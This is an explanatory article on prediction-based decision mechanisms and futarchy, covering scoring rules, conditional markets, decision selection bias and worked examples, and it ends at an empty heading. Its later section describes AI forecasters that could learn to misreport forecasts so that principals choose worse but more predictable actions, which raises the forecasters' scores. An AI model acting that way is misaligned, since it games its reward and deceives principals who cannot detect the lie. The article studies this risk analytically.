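# Whether prediction-based decision mechanisms can be made robust enough for use by AI systems

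## What does it mean to let forecasts choose an action?

A prediction-based decision mechanism collects forecasts of what each available action would lead to, then applies a rule to those forecasts to choose an action. The forecasters may be traders in a market, paid experts or AI models. Economists call the person or institution that needs the decision the principal. The best-known example is the decision market, which the economist Robin Hanson proposed in the 1990s and later made the basis of a form of government called futarchy.

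Governments and firms have long consulted forecasts while remaining free to ignore them. In the strictest prediction-based decision mechanisms, a rule chooses the action based on the forecasts, and nobody can override it. The quality of the decision then depends heavily on what the forecasts measure and why the forecasters gave them.

### Paying for an honest forecast

A probability forecast gives each possible outcome a number between 0 and 1, and the numbers add up to 1. One day's weather cannot prove a 70% forecast of rain right or wrong, so forecasters are usually paid for accuracy through a scoring rule, a formula that turns the forecast and the eventual outcome into a payment. By the standard definitions, a scoring rule is proper if a forecaster maximises its expected payment by reporting what it believes, and strictly proper if every other report has a lower expected payment (Wang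 and Pfeiffer, 2021, *Securities Based Decision Markets*).

The quadratic score is the easiest example. Let x be 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not, let r be the reported probability, and let the payment be 1 − (x − r)² dollars. Take a forecaster who believes the chance is 0.7. An honest report earns 91 cents if the event happens and 51 cents if it does not, which averages out at 79 cents. Exaggerating to 0.9 earns 99 cents or 19 cents, an average of 75. Retreating to 0.5 earns 75 cents either way. For a forecaster with belief p, the expected payment from any report r is

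1 − p(1 − p) − (r − p)²

and the report appears only in the last term, which vanishes when r equals p.

All this assumes that the forecaster cannot affect the outcome. If the report helps decide which action the principal takes, it can also change p. The forecaster then has an incentive to influence the middle term, which is smaller when the outcome is more certain.

### From a bet to a decision

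In a prediction market, traders buy and sell contracts whose payout depends on a future event. If a contract pays $1 when the event happens and trades at 30 cents, we can interpret the price as a forecast of 30%. This interpretation is approximate because a dollar may be worth more to traders in some circumstances than in others, but Wang and Pfeiffer report that researchers do not consider this critical in typical uses.

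A scoring rule can be turned into a market. In Hanson's market scoring rule, anyone may change the current forecast and receives the score of the new forecast minus the score of the old one. With the quadratic score, a trader who moves the forecast from 0.5 to 0.7 gains 16 cents if the event happens and loses 24 cents if it does not. A trader who believes the probability is 0.7 expects to gain 4 cents from this move. The sponsor of the market therefore pays for improvements to the forecast and avoids buying the same information twice.

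A conditional contract adds a condition to a bet. Hanson's *Policy Markets* (1996) used that year's American presidential election as an example. Traders would bet on whether the United States would go to war, and the market would call off all bets if Bill Clinton lost. Because traders would get their money back in that case, they could ignore it when deciding what to pay. A second market would call off all bets if Clinton won, and the difference between the two prices would estimate whether war was more or less likely under him. Hanson also described a version in which the market never calls off bets. Traders exchange an asset that pays $1 if Clinton wins and war follows for some fraction of an asset that pays $1 if Clinton wins. If the two assets are worth 6 cents and 60 cents, the fraction is one tenth, which is the probability of war given a Clinton victory.

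A decision market consists of one conditional market for each action, plus a decision rule that chooses an action based on the prices. Suppose a water company must either reline an old main or replace it, and cares only about whether the main then goes two years without a leak. The company announces the date of the decision, the rule it will follow and the inspector who will report on leaks. It then opens one market for relining and one for replacement. The contract in each market pays $1 if the company takes that action and the main goes two years without a leak. If the company does not take that action, buyer and seller get their money back.

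Ana, an engineer who knows the local soil, thinks a new main would have an 80% chance of lasting the two years. Ben is less hopeful and offers replacement contracts at 60 cents. Ana buys 100 of them. She deposits $60 and Ben deposits $40, and the operator holds the $100, which one of them will collect if the company replaces the main. Ana thinks she would then have an 80% chance of gaining $40 and a 20% chance of losing $60, so she expects to make $20. If the company relines the main instead, she breaks even. She is therefore willing to buy at any price below 80 cents, however likely she thinks replacement is. Other traders join in, and when the markets close, replacement contracts are at 75 cents and relining contracts are at 65.

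The company follows the max rule, which is to take the action with the best forecast, and replaces the main. The operator cancels every relining trade and returns the deposits. Settlement, which establishes the outcome and pays the forecasters, comes two years later. If the inspector has found no leak, Ana collects the $100; otherwise Ben does. The people who traded relining contracts never learn whether they were right, and a trader who pushed the relining price too low loses no money.

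Outcomes can also be quantities. Hanson's 2007 revision of *Shall We Vote on Values, But Bet on Beliefs?* describes contracts that pay in proportion to some measure W, scaled from 0 to 1, so that the price under a new policy N estimates E[W|N], the expected value of W given N. Decision rules vary too. In one of the paper's scenarios, investors trade a company's shares in two conditional markets, one for keeping the chief executive and one for dismissal. The board must dismiss the chief executive if, for 90% of the last week of a quarter, the bid price in the dismissal market is higher than the ask price in the other market. In another scenario, a central bank follows three markets every week, one each for raising interest rates, lowering them and leaving them unchanged.

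### The origin of decision markets and futarchy

Hanson posted *Policy Markets* on 25 April 1996. Decision markets got their name from the article "Decision Markets", published in the magazine *IEEE Intelligent Systems* in 1999, as Hanson recounts in *Futarchy's Minor Flaw* (2025). Hanson's talk *Decision Markets* (1999), given that October, presented the idea as a rival to policy advice from the media, academics and advocates, using the example of forecasting crime under gun control. *My Best Idea* (2026), Hanson's essay for the proposal's thirtieth anniversary, traces it to two older ideas, that speculative markets are good at pooling information and that information is valuable mainly because it improves particular decisions. Together, these suggest that the most useful markets estimate what follows from a particular choice. The essay dates the first trials to the last few years, and Hanson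 attributes the delay to the politics of decision-making inside organisations.

Futarchy applies the idea to government. The name goes back at least to the first version of *Shall We Vote on Values, But Bet on Beliefs?* (Hanson 2000). Voters would elect representatives to define national welfare and oversee its measurement, and traders would forecast it with and without each proposed policy. A proposal would become law whenever market prices clearly implied that it would raise expected welfare. The 2007 version suggests starting from gross domestic product and adding factors such as leisure, health and environmental quality. Its case rests on three assumptions: democracies fail largely because they do not pool available information, speculative markets are the best general institutions we know of for pooling it, and people can tell after the fact whether a nation is rich and happy or poor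 and miserable.

There are two reasons to use markets rather than a committee of experts. The first is that markets pay for accuracy. Hanson remarks in *Issues In Information Market Design* that conversation would probably be enough if people were always open and honest. When they aren't, a market offers money to anyone who can correct the price. Hanson's manifesto *Futarchy* adds that people who know they lack expertise stay out of the market, and people who wrongly think they have it lose money until they stop. The second reason is that useful knowledge is scattered among people whom no committee would think to ask, or who would not dare to answer. In the dismissal scenario, for example, a junior employee called "Disgruntled Jones" can trade on a low opinion of the chief executive without fear of retribution, because the trades are anonymous.

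There is fairly good evidence that markets pool information well. Hanson's 2007 paper cites studies in which racetrack odds improved on racetrack experts and orange juice futures improved on government weather forecasts. Betting markets came closer than major polls to the results of American presidential elections in 451 of 596 comparisons, and markets beat Hewlett-Packard's official forecasts of its printer sales in 6 of 8 cases. Laboratory markets have worked with as few as four traders, but they have failed when the traders' information was too complex for the number of assets on offer and nobody had a direct incentive to reveal what they knew. None of the field comparisons involved a rule that turned the price into an action, so they show that prices can be accurate, but not that prices stay accurate when a decision depends on them. The paper works through thirty-three objections to futarchy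 and aims only to make it plausible enough for a prototype.

### Three uses by AI

AI systems can enter these mechanisms as forecasters, as the setting in which a market runs, or as agents whose actions need approval.

Using AI models as forecasters changes the original design least. *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2025) studies an arrangement in which a principal asks models what would follow from each action and then chooses among the actions. This arrangement builds on an older safety proposal called Oracle AI, which would restrict highly capable systems to making predictions and keep them from pursuing goals of their own. AI models can also trade. *Beyond Forecasting* (2026) examines Raven-Agent, a system that estimates the probability that a contract on the exchange Polymarket will pay out, compares the estimate with the price and proposes a stake. Of the 59 trading decisions in its archive,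 44 passed checks on such things as liquidity and the clarity of the question. Accurate AI traders may still withhold information. In the experimental prediction markets of *Information Aggregation with AI Agents* (2026), AI agents on average hoarded information in 99% of markets, making public announcements that were much shorter than their private reasoning and detached from it in meaning. However, prompting the agents to behave strategically made no difference to how well the markets pooled information.

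A market can also run inside a single AI system, with software components as the traders. *Decision Market Based Learning For Multi-agent Contextual Bandit Problems* (2022) applies decision markets to the contextual bandit, a standard learning problem in which a system observes a situation, picks one of several actions and sees the reward for that action alone. Learning agents forecast the consequences of the actions, and the market combines their forecasts to choose one. Instead of paying the agents money, the system can use their scores as a training signal, and training on a proper score helps them forecast more accurately.

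In the remaining use, one AI system proposes actions and a separate predictor screens them, so forecasts choose actions through a veto instead of the max rule. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) proposes a predictor called Scientist AI, which would estimate the probability that another system's proposed action leads to harm and serve as a guardrail, blocking the action when the risk is too high. In the newer version by Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, the guardrail compares the log-odds of harm (the logarithm of p/(1 − p)) with and without the action, and withholds the output when the increase exceeds a set threshold. If harm has a probability of 1 in 1,000 without the action and 1 in 100 with it, the odds rise about tenfold and the log-odds by about 2.3. This design has no market or fee. Bengio and colleagues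 require that training never reward the predictor for the consequences of its predictions, because they want it to have no stake in those consequences.

Abram Demski, an AI alignment researcher, has suggested viewing a working futarchy as an agent, since it takes in information and selects actions according to a stated goal. One can then ask whether it is aligned, meaning whether its actions serve its constituents' interests. Demski thought it might not be, even if every trader followed the rules, and hoped that aligning it might be an easier version of the problem of aligning an AI. He also thought a misaligned futarchy was less alarming than a misaligned superhuman AI, because a futarchy consists of people, who can stop. This reason is weaker if most of the traders are AI systems.

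### What "robust" means

From here on, a robust mechanism is one that meets four requirements. The first is that its forecasts describe the effects of actions. This is difficult because a conditional price estimates what will happen given that the principal takes an action, and the principal's choice may reflect information that the traders lack. The water company might replace mains only in years when it can also afford good maintenance. Contracts conditional on replacement would then fetch a high price even if new pipes were no better than relined ones.

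Forecasters must also benefit from reporting honestly, even when their reports decide what the principal does. Nobody should be able to buy the decision. For example, a contractor hoping to lay the new main could buy replacement contracts at inflated prices and treat the loss as a cost of winning the job. Hanson's slides *Conditional Markets* (2002) list this among the potential problems, since gains from the decision might outweigh losses on the trades.

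The last requirement is that errors do not lead to catastrophe. Even an honest forecaster can make harmful errors out of ignorance, and Bengio and colleagues exclude from their safety argument harms from honest mistakes due to too little data or computing power. If the forecasts about the water main are wrong, the company pays for a repair and knows more next time. An AI agent with wide powers could take an action so harmful that there would be no chance to learn from the mistake, so a mechanism that governs such an agent would need to do more than be right on average.

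## Do conditional forecasts show what an action would cause?

A conditional price often forecasts the same outcome that the action would cause, and supporters of decision markets tend to treat the two as one. In 2026, after news of a scandal, the market probability that Graham Platner would drop out of Maine's Democratic primary rose from 9% to 96% in a day, while the probability that the Democrats would win the election rose from 54% to 63%. Marginal Revolution's *From Prediction Markets to Decision Markets and Beyond!* (2026) divided the second change by the first and concluded that Platner was lowering the Democrats' chance of winning by about 10 percentage points. It added that Hanson's refundable contracts would give cleaner conditional probabilities all the time, "which is exactly what a decision maker needs".

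Refunds spare traders from guessing whether Platner will drop out. But suppose he would stay only if the scandal turned out to be minor. Contracts conditional on his staying would then pay out only if the scandal was minor, so their price would be high. The gap between the two prices would therefore understate the harm of his staying regardless of how serious the scandal was.

P(Y | X) is the probability of Y in cases where X happens, while P(Y | do(X)) is the probability of Y if someone intervenes to make X happen. Hanson calls the difference between the two in a decision market "decision selection bias."

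### Why refunds make traders price the choice as well as the action

Let x be the price of a conditional contract, q the probability that the principal takes the action, and h the probability of a good outcome in the cases where the principal takes it. A refund adds nothing to the buyer's profit or loss, so the expected profit is

q(h − x)

The buyer breaks even when x equals h, whatever q is. So Ana, the engineer in the water company example, didn't need to consider how likely the company was to replace the main, but she did need to consider why it would, because h is an average over the situations in which the company chooses replacement. An AI forecaster that is scored only on the actions the principal takes also has h as its target.

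No other payout formula solves this problem as long as traders receive refunds. Two traders may agree about how likely the contract is to stand and about everything that follows if it does, but disagree about what the action would do in the cases where the contract is refunded. They expect the same profit at every price, so they trade alike, even though they disagree about the action's overall effect.

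In *Prediction market does not imply causation*, the pseudonymous blogger Dynomight describes a bet on a treaty and emissions. If the treaty becomes law, one side pays $1 if emissions go up and the other pays $9 if they go down. If the treaty fails, the bet is cancelled. If many people settle on this 9:1 ratio, emissions rise in about 90% of the worlds where the treaty becomes law. But governments might ratify the treaty only when emissions are already climbing fast. The chance of an increase could then be high even if the treaty makes emissions lower than they would otherwise be.

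Anders_H's *Prediction Markets are Confounded* (2015) gives a numerical example. American voters want to know whether electing Hillary Clinton or Jeb Bush would make a North Korean nuclear attack more likely. The world is in one of seven equally likely states, and everyone knows that the choice of president does not affect whether an attack happens in any of them. Kim Jong-un stays in power in four states. Clinton and Bush each win two of these, and each faces an attack in one. Rebels overthrow Kim in the other three states, where there is no attack. Clinton wins one of these and Bush wins two.

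Forcing either candidate into office would leave the chance of an attack at 2/7. But Clinton wins in three of the possible states and Bush wins in four, and each group includes one state with an attack. The conditional prices are therefore 1/3 and 1/4, and a voter who relied on them would choose Bush to reduce a risk that the choice doesn't affect. Kim's survival is a confounder because it affects both who wins and whether there is an attack. No trader in this example is ignorant or irrational, and none has private information.

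One could correct for the confounder with more markets. If Kim stays, the chance of an attack is 1/2 under either candidate, and if he falls it is zero. Weighting these by the 4/7 chance that he stays gives the correct answer of 2/7 for both candidates. Anders_H doubted that this would be practical, because people may disagree about what the confounders are and the number of markets grows exponentially with the number of confounders. Ten yes-or-no confounders would give 1,024 combinations. In the comments, a researcher on causal inference replied that when few of the variables influence one another directly, some causal quantities can be recovered without exponentially many markets.

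Anders_H also wrote that a simpler remedy would work in theory. The government would commit to choosing the president on the closing prices alone and would reverse all trades on the losing candidate. Kim's fate could then affect the election only through the prices.

### The coin market

Dynomight argued, using an example with two coins, that letting the market choose the action is not enough to make conditional forecasts show what the action would cause. In 2025 Bolton Bailey, a user of the play-money forecasting site Manifold, set up a real version of the market. Coin A was an ordinary coin with a 60% chance of heads. Coin B was a trick coin that would always land heads or always land tails, with a 59% chance that it was the all-heads kind. Twenty-four hours before the markets closed, traders would learn which kind it was. At the close, the coin with the higher price would be flipped, each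 of its contracts would pay $1 if it landed heads, and traders in the other coin would get their money back.

Anyone who had to pick a coin on the first day should have picked A. Traders nevertheless bid B up to about 90 cents.

To see why, take someone who buys a B contract at price x before the announcement. With probability 0.59, B is all heads. Its price then shoots up, it gets the flip, and the buyer gains 1 − x. With probability 0.41, B is all tails. Let c be the chance that the operator cancels the B market in that case, because traders have sold B and coin A has won. The buyer then gets a refund, and loses x only in the remaining cases. The expected profit is

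0.59(1 − x) − 0.41(1 − c)x

which is zero when

x = 0.59 / (1 − 0.41c)

With no chance of cancellation, the contract is worth 59 cents. If it is always cancelled when B is all tails, it is worth a full dollar, because the buyer is either paid or refunded. A price of 90 cents implies that c, the chance of cancellation when B is all tails, is about 84%. A much smaller chance would still put the coins in the wrong order, since B's break-even price passes 60 cents once c is above roughly 4%. Hanson's model is slightly different because it assumes the wrong coin wins equally often whichever kind B is. In that model, a price of 90 cents means the wrong coin wins about 14% of the time.

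*Manifold becomes a battleground for a long-standing debate*, from Manifold's newsletter, reports that another user tried to close the gap by opening derivative markets on the two coins, but the gap remained. The newsletter still argues that the case is artificial, because real decision-makers seldom know the exact odds of their options and seldom schedule the decisive revelation for the day before they choose. It compares the coin market to gerrymandering, a real fault of district elections that a careful designer can limit.

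The coin market also leads to a good decision. Dynomight accepted that the prices matched the causal odds by the time the market closed, when everybody knew which kind of coin B was. If traders respond correctly to the announcement, the rule selects B when it is certain to land heads and A otherwise, so the overall chance of heads is 0.59 + 0.41 × 0.60, or about 84%. The 90-cent price would have misled only someone who took it beforehand to be the probability that B would land heads if flipped.

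Dynomight's follow-up removes that defence. The coins are the same, but every day the operator draws a whole number from 1 to 30. A 1 resolves the markets at once, a 2 reveals what kind of coin B is, and any other number changes nothing. Resolution and revelation are equally likely to come first. If resolution comes first, the rule flips B as long as B has the higher price, and a B contract is worth 59 cents. If revelation comes first, the contract either pays a dollar or comes back. The buyer breaks even when

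½(0.59 − x) + ½ × 0.59(1 − x) = 0

so x is about 74 cents. In half of all runs the operator would therefore flip B, with its 59% chance of heads, in preference to A with 60%. A loss of one percentage point is trivial, but B would still trade at 74 cents if A had a 70% chance of heads, and the rule would then give up 11 points. Here the bias lasts until the moment of decision and changes the decision for the worse.

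### Hanson's reply

Hanson accepts that both coin games produce badly biased prices and that acting on a naive reading of them would be a mistake. He argues that the bias arises only when traders set a price before new information appears and somebody then uses that information to decide, so a designer can avoid the bias by avoiding this sequence.

Hanson had worked on the problem since 1999. *Decision Selection Bias*, a post on Hanson's blog Overcoming Bias, illustrates it with a board that knows more than investors do about whether to dismiss the chief executive. A simplified version has two equally likely situations. In one, the shares will be worth $100 if the chief executive goes and $80 if he stays, so the board dismisses him. In the other, they will be worth $110 if he goes and $120 if he stays, so the board keeps him. On average, the shares would be worth $105 if he were dismissed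 and $100 if he stayed, so dismissal is better. But investors who buy shares conditional on dismissal will own them only in the first situation, so they pay $100, and those who buy conditional on his staying pay $120. Judged by these prices, keeping him seems better by $20.

The board in this example does not need the market's forecasts, because it already knows which situation it is in. The danger is to an outsider, such as a shareholder or a newly appointed director, who follows the prices without knowing what the board knows.

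Hanson regards such reversals as rare. The post draws the possible share values as an oval, notes that its main example is a worst case, and shows that under most other correlations between the two values the prices still rank the actions correctly. The drawings don't show how often boards, ministers or AI systems know things that traders do not, and they concern only the ranking. A principal who also cares about the size of the effect, perhaps because one action costs more, could be misled even when the ranking is right.

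Either the market should decide directly, or the people who decide should trade in it so that the price reflects their information. The organisers should announce the decision time and use prices from a short period just before it. Overcoming Bias also suggests paying more for information immediately before that period, so that less news arrives during it. Choosing some actions at random would also break the correlation between the decision and information missing from the price, but it would sometimes mean taking a worse action.

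When the right moment to decide is uncertain, Hanson would make waiting one of the options. In Dynomight's second game, there would be three contracts each day, for flipping A, flipping B and putting off the decision. If waiting does no harm and B's nature is sure to become known eventually, the waiting contract is worth about 84 cents. The contract for flipping B today is worth only 59 cents, because nobody can learn anything between the setting of today's price and today's flip. The decision would therefore be put off, which is the right choice. However, this remedy requires a new set of markets at every step, which spreads the same traders more thinly.

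These conditions are stricter than they look. In Hanson's dismissal scenario, the board acts on bids from the whole last week of a quarter. News on Wednesday can affect the decision after traders have set Monday's prices, so the same problem arises within the week. It also arises if a board may veto the result after the market closes.

FutureSearch, a forecasting company, has reached similar conditions through practice. It relies on a forecast being causal when four conditions hold: a specific person is deciding, that person supplies the context, the decision is soon, and it is hard to undo. In its experience, conditional forecasts that fail to reflect causes usually violate at least one of these conditions. The company thinks this approach works for cases such as grantmaking, but does not claim to have a general solution. It worries most that a principal will believe a forecast is causal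 when it is not, because the principal could not detect the mistake from the number itself.

### When the traders hold the missing information

In the coin games, new information comes from an announcement. A market with no announcement, where each trader privately holds some of the information, is a harder test of Hanson's reply. Markets are meant to pool such information, so a remedy that failed here would be of little use.

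Suppose coin A lands heads 80% of the time. Coin B lands heads if at least one of two random bits is 1, and tails if both are 0, so it has a 75% chance of heads before anyone sees the bits. One group of traders sees one bit, trades in the morning and goes home. A different group sees the other bit and trades until the close. Only the closing prices decide which coin to flip, and each group is large enough that competition drives the price to that group's best estimate.

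A morning trader who sees a 0 thinks B has a 50% chance of heads. If the afternoon bit is 1, the afternoon traders will keep B's price above A's, and B is certain to land heads. If it is 0, they will sell B, A will be flipped instead, and the morning buyers will get refunds. A B contract is therefore worth nearly a dollar in the morning whether a trader has seen a 0 or a 1, so the afternoon traders learn nothing from the morning price. When their own bit is 0, they price B at 50 cents and A is flipped, even if the morning bit was 1 and B was certain to land heads.

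Hanson's condition holds at the close, since the decision uses only information that is in the closing prices. The closing price of B is also a correct estimate given what the afternoon traders know. But half of the available information has been lost, so the market gets heads 90% of the time instead of the 95% it would have got with full pooling.

Hanson's remedy works in this case if the morning traders, who have the information, return for the last few minutes. Those who saw a 1 will buy every B contract on offer at 50 cents, and B's price will rise above A's. But early prices then mean little, and the result depends on a short burst of trading. AI traders could watch the market continuously, so they could be present at the end more easily than people, but they would have the same reason to wait until then to trade.

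By the same reasoning, the least trustworthy prices are those for options that would be chosen only if new information favored them. For example, the water company might add a third option, moving the main to a new route, which makes sense only if a survey on Friday finds the ground unstable. Before the survey, traders can buy contracts on the new route with almost no risk, because they will get refunds unless the survey makes it the best choice. The price may therefore be high without reflecting the merits of moving the main today. But a trader whose purchase would put the new route in first place before the survey cannot assume that somebody else has found a good reason for it, and stands to lose money if there is none.

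### The Bronze Bull

A critic of futarchy has argued that traders' own beliefs can create the correlation, so the bias can arise without outside news or a well-informed board. In the critic's example, somebody proposes spending half a billion dollars on a bronze bull in Times Square. The statue would make the country slightly worse off, but traders may think that a nation approves such a thing only when its economy is strong. Contracts conditional on approval would then be bets on a strong economy.

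Let good and bad times be equally likely, with welfare of 1 in good times and 0.5 in bad. The statue lowers welfare by 0.05 in either case. Suppose the market approves it with probability 0.8 in good times and 0.2 in bad. Because the two kinds of times are equally likely, approval means an 80% chance of good times and rejection a 20% chance. Expected welfare is

given approval: 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.5 − 0.05 = 0.85

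given rejection: 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.60

Forecast welfare is 0.25 higher if the statue is approved than if it is not, even though building it lowers welfare by 0.05. The difference of 0.30 arises because approval is evidence about the state of the economy. The same bias can make useful policies look harmful. If the probabilities were reversed, a bailout that raised welfare by 0.05 but was adopted mainly in bad times would lose the comparison by 0.25.

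The size of the bias depends on how much traders already know. If they were 99% sure of good times, they would learn little from approval. The signal would then be worth only about 0.02, and the statue would lose. The critic concludes that decision markets are least reliable when traders are most uncertain, which is also when an organisation has most to gain from pooling their information.

The argument so far takes the approval probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 as given, but in a futarchy the prices determine approval. If the final prices alone fix the decision, then anything that influences it has already had its effect through the prices by the close. Once those prices are known, approval is no longer correlated with good times. Let g be the probability of good times given everything traders know at that moment, including the prices. Expected welfare is 0.5 + 0.5g without the statue and 0.45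 + 0.5g with it, so the statue loses by 0.05 whatever the value of g.

The statue wins only if traders price the two contracts as if the economy were in different states. This can happen because traders lose nothing by mispricing a contract that the operator will cancel. Say g is 0.5 and approval contracts trade at 70 cents, their correct value. Rejection contracts are worth 75 cents but trade at 60, because traders believe that only a country in trouble would reject the statue. The statue goes ahead, everyone in the rejection market gets a refund, and the belief is never tested. A small trader who spots the error can buy rejection contracts, but will also just get a refund.

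A trader with enough money to push the rejection price above 70 cents can profit. The proposal then fails, the contracts stand, and the trader has paid between 60 and a little over 70 cents for something worth 75. The rejection isn't evidence of bad times, because the trader caused it. The critic's claim that nobody can profit by correcting the bias is therefore true only for traders too small to tip the decision.

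The critic also explains why traders might accept the superstition. Someone with private news about the economy would normally have to trade in both markets, tying up money in the one the operator will cancel. If approval goes with good times, that person can put all the money into the contract that is more likely to stand. This makes the correlation more plausible in thin markets with little capital, but it does not make it the normal result, and there is no field evidence on how often it happens. The example does show that giving the market full control is not enough, because someone must also have the funds and the motive to compare the two prices near the close.

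### Does futarchy follow evidential decision theory?

Philosophers have argued for decades over two theories of rational choice. Evidential decision theory recommends the action that would be the best news to learn one had taken, so it relies on P(Y | X). Causal decision theory recommends the action with the best effects, so it relies on P(Y | do(X)). The theories disagree in Newcomb's problem, where you can take a closed box alone or take it together with an open box containing a thousand dollars. A very reliable predictor has put a million dollars in the closed box if it expected you to take only that box, and nothing if it expected you to take both. Evidential decision theory recommends taking only the closed box, because doing so is strong evidence that the million is there. Causal decision theory recommends taking both, because the contents are already fixed and the open box adds a thousand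 dollars either way.

Because conditional contracts estimate P(Y | X), several critics say futarchy follows evidential decision theory. Anders_H made this comparison in 2015 and, considering evidential decision theory simply wrong, counted it against futarchy. Caspar Oesterheld made a general version of the claim in 2017. The post *Conditional prediction markets are evidential, not causal* applied it to an invented law, the DRESS-WELL act. In the example, the probability of a boom in Crocs rises from 5% to 10% conditional on the law passing. The law may still have no effect on sales, if the president would pass it only after early signs that they were rising sharply. Hanson himself, in slides from 2002, called decision selection bias "related to" Newcomb's problem.

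*No, Futarchy Doesn't Have This EDT Flaw* (EDT is short for evidential decision theory) argues that real decision-makers are somewhat unpredictable, so prices must allow for the chance that they act against the market's advice. The post estimates that when President Trump announced tariffs, markets reacted only about 10% as much as they would have if traders had expected the tariffs to last. Traders thought the government would probably respond to the fall in prices, but might not. The post argues that prices therefore already capture some of the causal difference between actions. To capture more of it, a principal could commit to choosing at random one time in a thousand and cancelling the bets the rest of the time.

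Only the deliberate random choice clearly meets the objection. The choices of a president who ignores the markets may look random to traders but still have reasons behind them, and those reasons may affect the economy in other ways. If a president who ignores the markets on tariffs also tends to ignore them on other matters, the price has the same kind of selection bias as before.

A commenter on *No, Futarchy Doesn't Have This EDT Flaw* questioned the labels "evidential" and "causal" for decision markets, because the two decision theories agree in everyday problems and differ only in strange ones like Newcomb's, while the two kinds of market disagree in everyday problems. The commenter also applied the random scheme to Newcomb's problem, with one contract on finding the million after taking one box and another on finding it after taking both. If the predictor cannot foresee the random choices,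 the only stable result is that both contracts fall to zero and the principal takes both boxes, as causal decision theory recommends. If the predictor can foresee them, the one-box contract goes to 100%, the two-box contract goes to 0%, and the principal takes one box, so random choice does not always make a decision market follow causal decision theory.

A person who is deliberating usually knows their own reasons and so learns little from the choice itself, which explains the commenter's point about everyday problems. Traders often do not know the principal's reasons, so they learn a good deal from the choice. "Evidential" accurately describes what the contracts pay for, but it is a poor guide to what the whole mechanism will do, because that depends on how much the choice reveals beyond what the closing prices already contain.

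### Evidence from working markets

A later experiment on Manifold seemed to go better for futarchy. A user, Tumbles, played rock-paper-scissors against the site. Traders bet on three contracts, one for each move, on whether Manifold would win the match if it played that move. Manifold played the move with the highest price, and the operator cancelled the other two contracts. *Manifold becomes a battleground for a long-standing debate* reports that the market won four games to three, but doubts that the test means much. A player choosing at random would win such a match half the time.

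In the mid-2000s, Ford ran internal markets on whether proposed vehicle features would reach a threshold of customer interest if tested in conventional market research. This research was expensive, and Ford hoped to use employees' bets to choose which features to test. *Corporate Prediction Markets*, by the economists Bo Cowgill and Eric Zitzewitz, found that high prices were roughly accurate, but low and intermediate prices were far too optimistic. Features that traded below their initial price never reached the threshold.

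Decision selection bias could explain this. An employee who thought an in-car vacuum cleaner was a silly idea might still reason that Ford would test it only if somebody had seen merit in it, and that the operator would cancel the bet if Ford didn't test it. The price could then be moderate even if employees privately had a low opinion of the idea.

However, if traders reasoned this way and were right, their prices should have been accurate for the features that Ford did test. Selection bias makes conditional prices a poor guide to features in general, but not to the ones selected for testing. The explanation fits best if the records also include features that Ford never tested. Ford later told Cowgill and Zitzewitz that some features in these markets were never tested with customers, and that it may have unwound those markets and refunded traders even though the data showed them expiring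 at zero. Recording refunds as zeros would make reasonable conditional prices look far too optimistic.

Overconfidence among employees would by itself produce much the same pattern. Ford also stopped tying payouts to the research partway through the programme, because settlement would have shown traders which features it had tested and how customers had responded. The Ford markets are therefore suggestive at most. Ford also used them only as advice on which features to test, so they cannot show how prices behave when prices alone determine the choice.

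## Does a forecaster report honestly when the report decides the action?

Decision selection bias can mislead a principal even when every forecaster reports what it believes. Forecasters may also have a reason to lie when their forecasts determine the action.

A strictly proper score gives a forecaster the highest expected score for an honest report, as long as the forecaster cannot affect the outcome. Asking for a separate forecast for each action still leaves the forecaster some influence. The forecasts don't change how long a relined water main will last, but they determine whether the company relines the main or replaces it, and therefore which forecast the company can check.

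### Why paying for accuracy favours predictable actions

In 2010 Abraham Othman and Tuomas Sandholm studied a principal who consults one forecaster and follows the max rule. Hudson repeats their example, which uses the logarithmic score. The forecaster receives the natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the outcome that occurred. This score is never positive, so in practice the principal would add a flat fee, which doesn't affect the comparison.

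Action 1 succeeds with probability 0.5 and action 2 with probability 0.25. The forecaster knows this and the principal does not. If the forecaster reports both numbers honestly, the principal takes action 1 and the forecaster's average score is

0.5 ln 0.5 + 0.5 ln 0.5 = −0.693

If it reports 0.2 for action 1 and is honest about action 2, the principal takes action 2 and the average score is

0.25 ln 0.25 + 0.75 ln 0.75 = −0.562

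The lie raises the forecaster's score and halves the principal's chance of success. The principal can't detect it, because it never sees what action 1 would have done, and the forecast it can check, for action 2, was honest. Exaggerating action 2's chance of success would not have worked. The forecaster would have had to report more than 0.5 to get action 2 chosen, and a report of 0.51 scores −0.703 on average, slightly worse than honesty.

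Other scores have the same problem if they are symmetric, meaning that swapping the labels "success" and "failure" changes nothing. Under such a score, an honest forecast of 75% has the same expected payment as an honest forecast of 25%. Suppose the principal is choosing between an action with a 75% chance of success and one with a 25% chance. The forecaster can get the worse action chosen by understating the better one's chance, and its expected payment is the same either way, so it has no reason to prefer the better action. Othman and Sandholm proved that with one forecaster and the max rule, no symmetric score can guarantee that the principal takes the best action and gets an honest forecast of it, even if false forecasts are allowed for the actions not taken.

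With a strictly proper symmetric score, the forecaster's expected payment is lowest when the chosen action has a 50% chance of success, and it rises as that chance moves towards 0% or 100%. If there are two actions, the forecaster gains by steering the principal to the worse one whenever their chances of success add up to less than 100%. The forecaster has this incentive when the choice is between two experimental drugs that are each more likely to fail than to work. It doesn't have it with Ana's water main if the true chances are 80% for replacement and 65% for relining, because the better action is also the more predictable one.

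The conflict can be worse when there are more than two outcomes. Oesterheld and Conitzer's *Decision Scoring Rules* compares a best action that leads to any of m outcomes with equal probability and a bad action whose outcome is certain. Under a version of the quadratic score, an honest forecaster expects a score of 1/m if the best action is taken and 1 if the bad one is. With ten possible outcomes, it would score ten times as high by recommending the bad action. As an extreme case for powerful AI forecasters, Hudson mentions that dead people are much more predictable than living ones.

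*Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) proves a more general impossibility result for forecasts that affect outcomes. Making the forecast conditional on the action can ensure that a correct forecast exists, but the classical scoring rules still generally don't reward the forecaster for giving it.

An AI model has no use for a fee, so this applies only if the model acts as though it were maximising its score. Training on historical questions does not directly reward steering, because forecasts cannot change what has already happened. Hudson describes several ways a model might learn to steer anyway. It might search through possible reports for the one with the highest expected score. It might also generalise badly once it is in use and can detect that its reports influence outcomes. Competition could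 have the same effect without any change to training, if customers keep whichever model has the best record and models that steer have better records.

### The futarchy exploit

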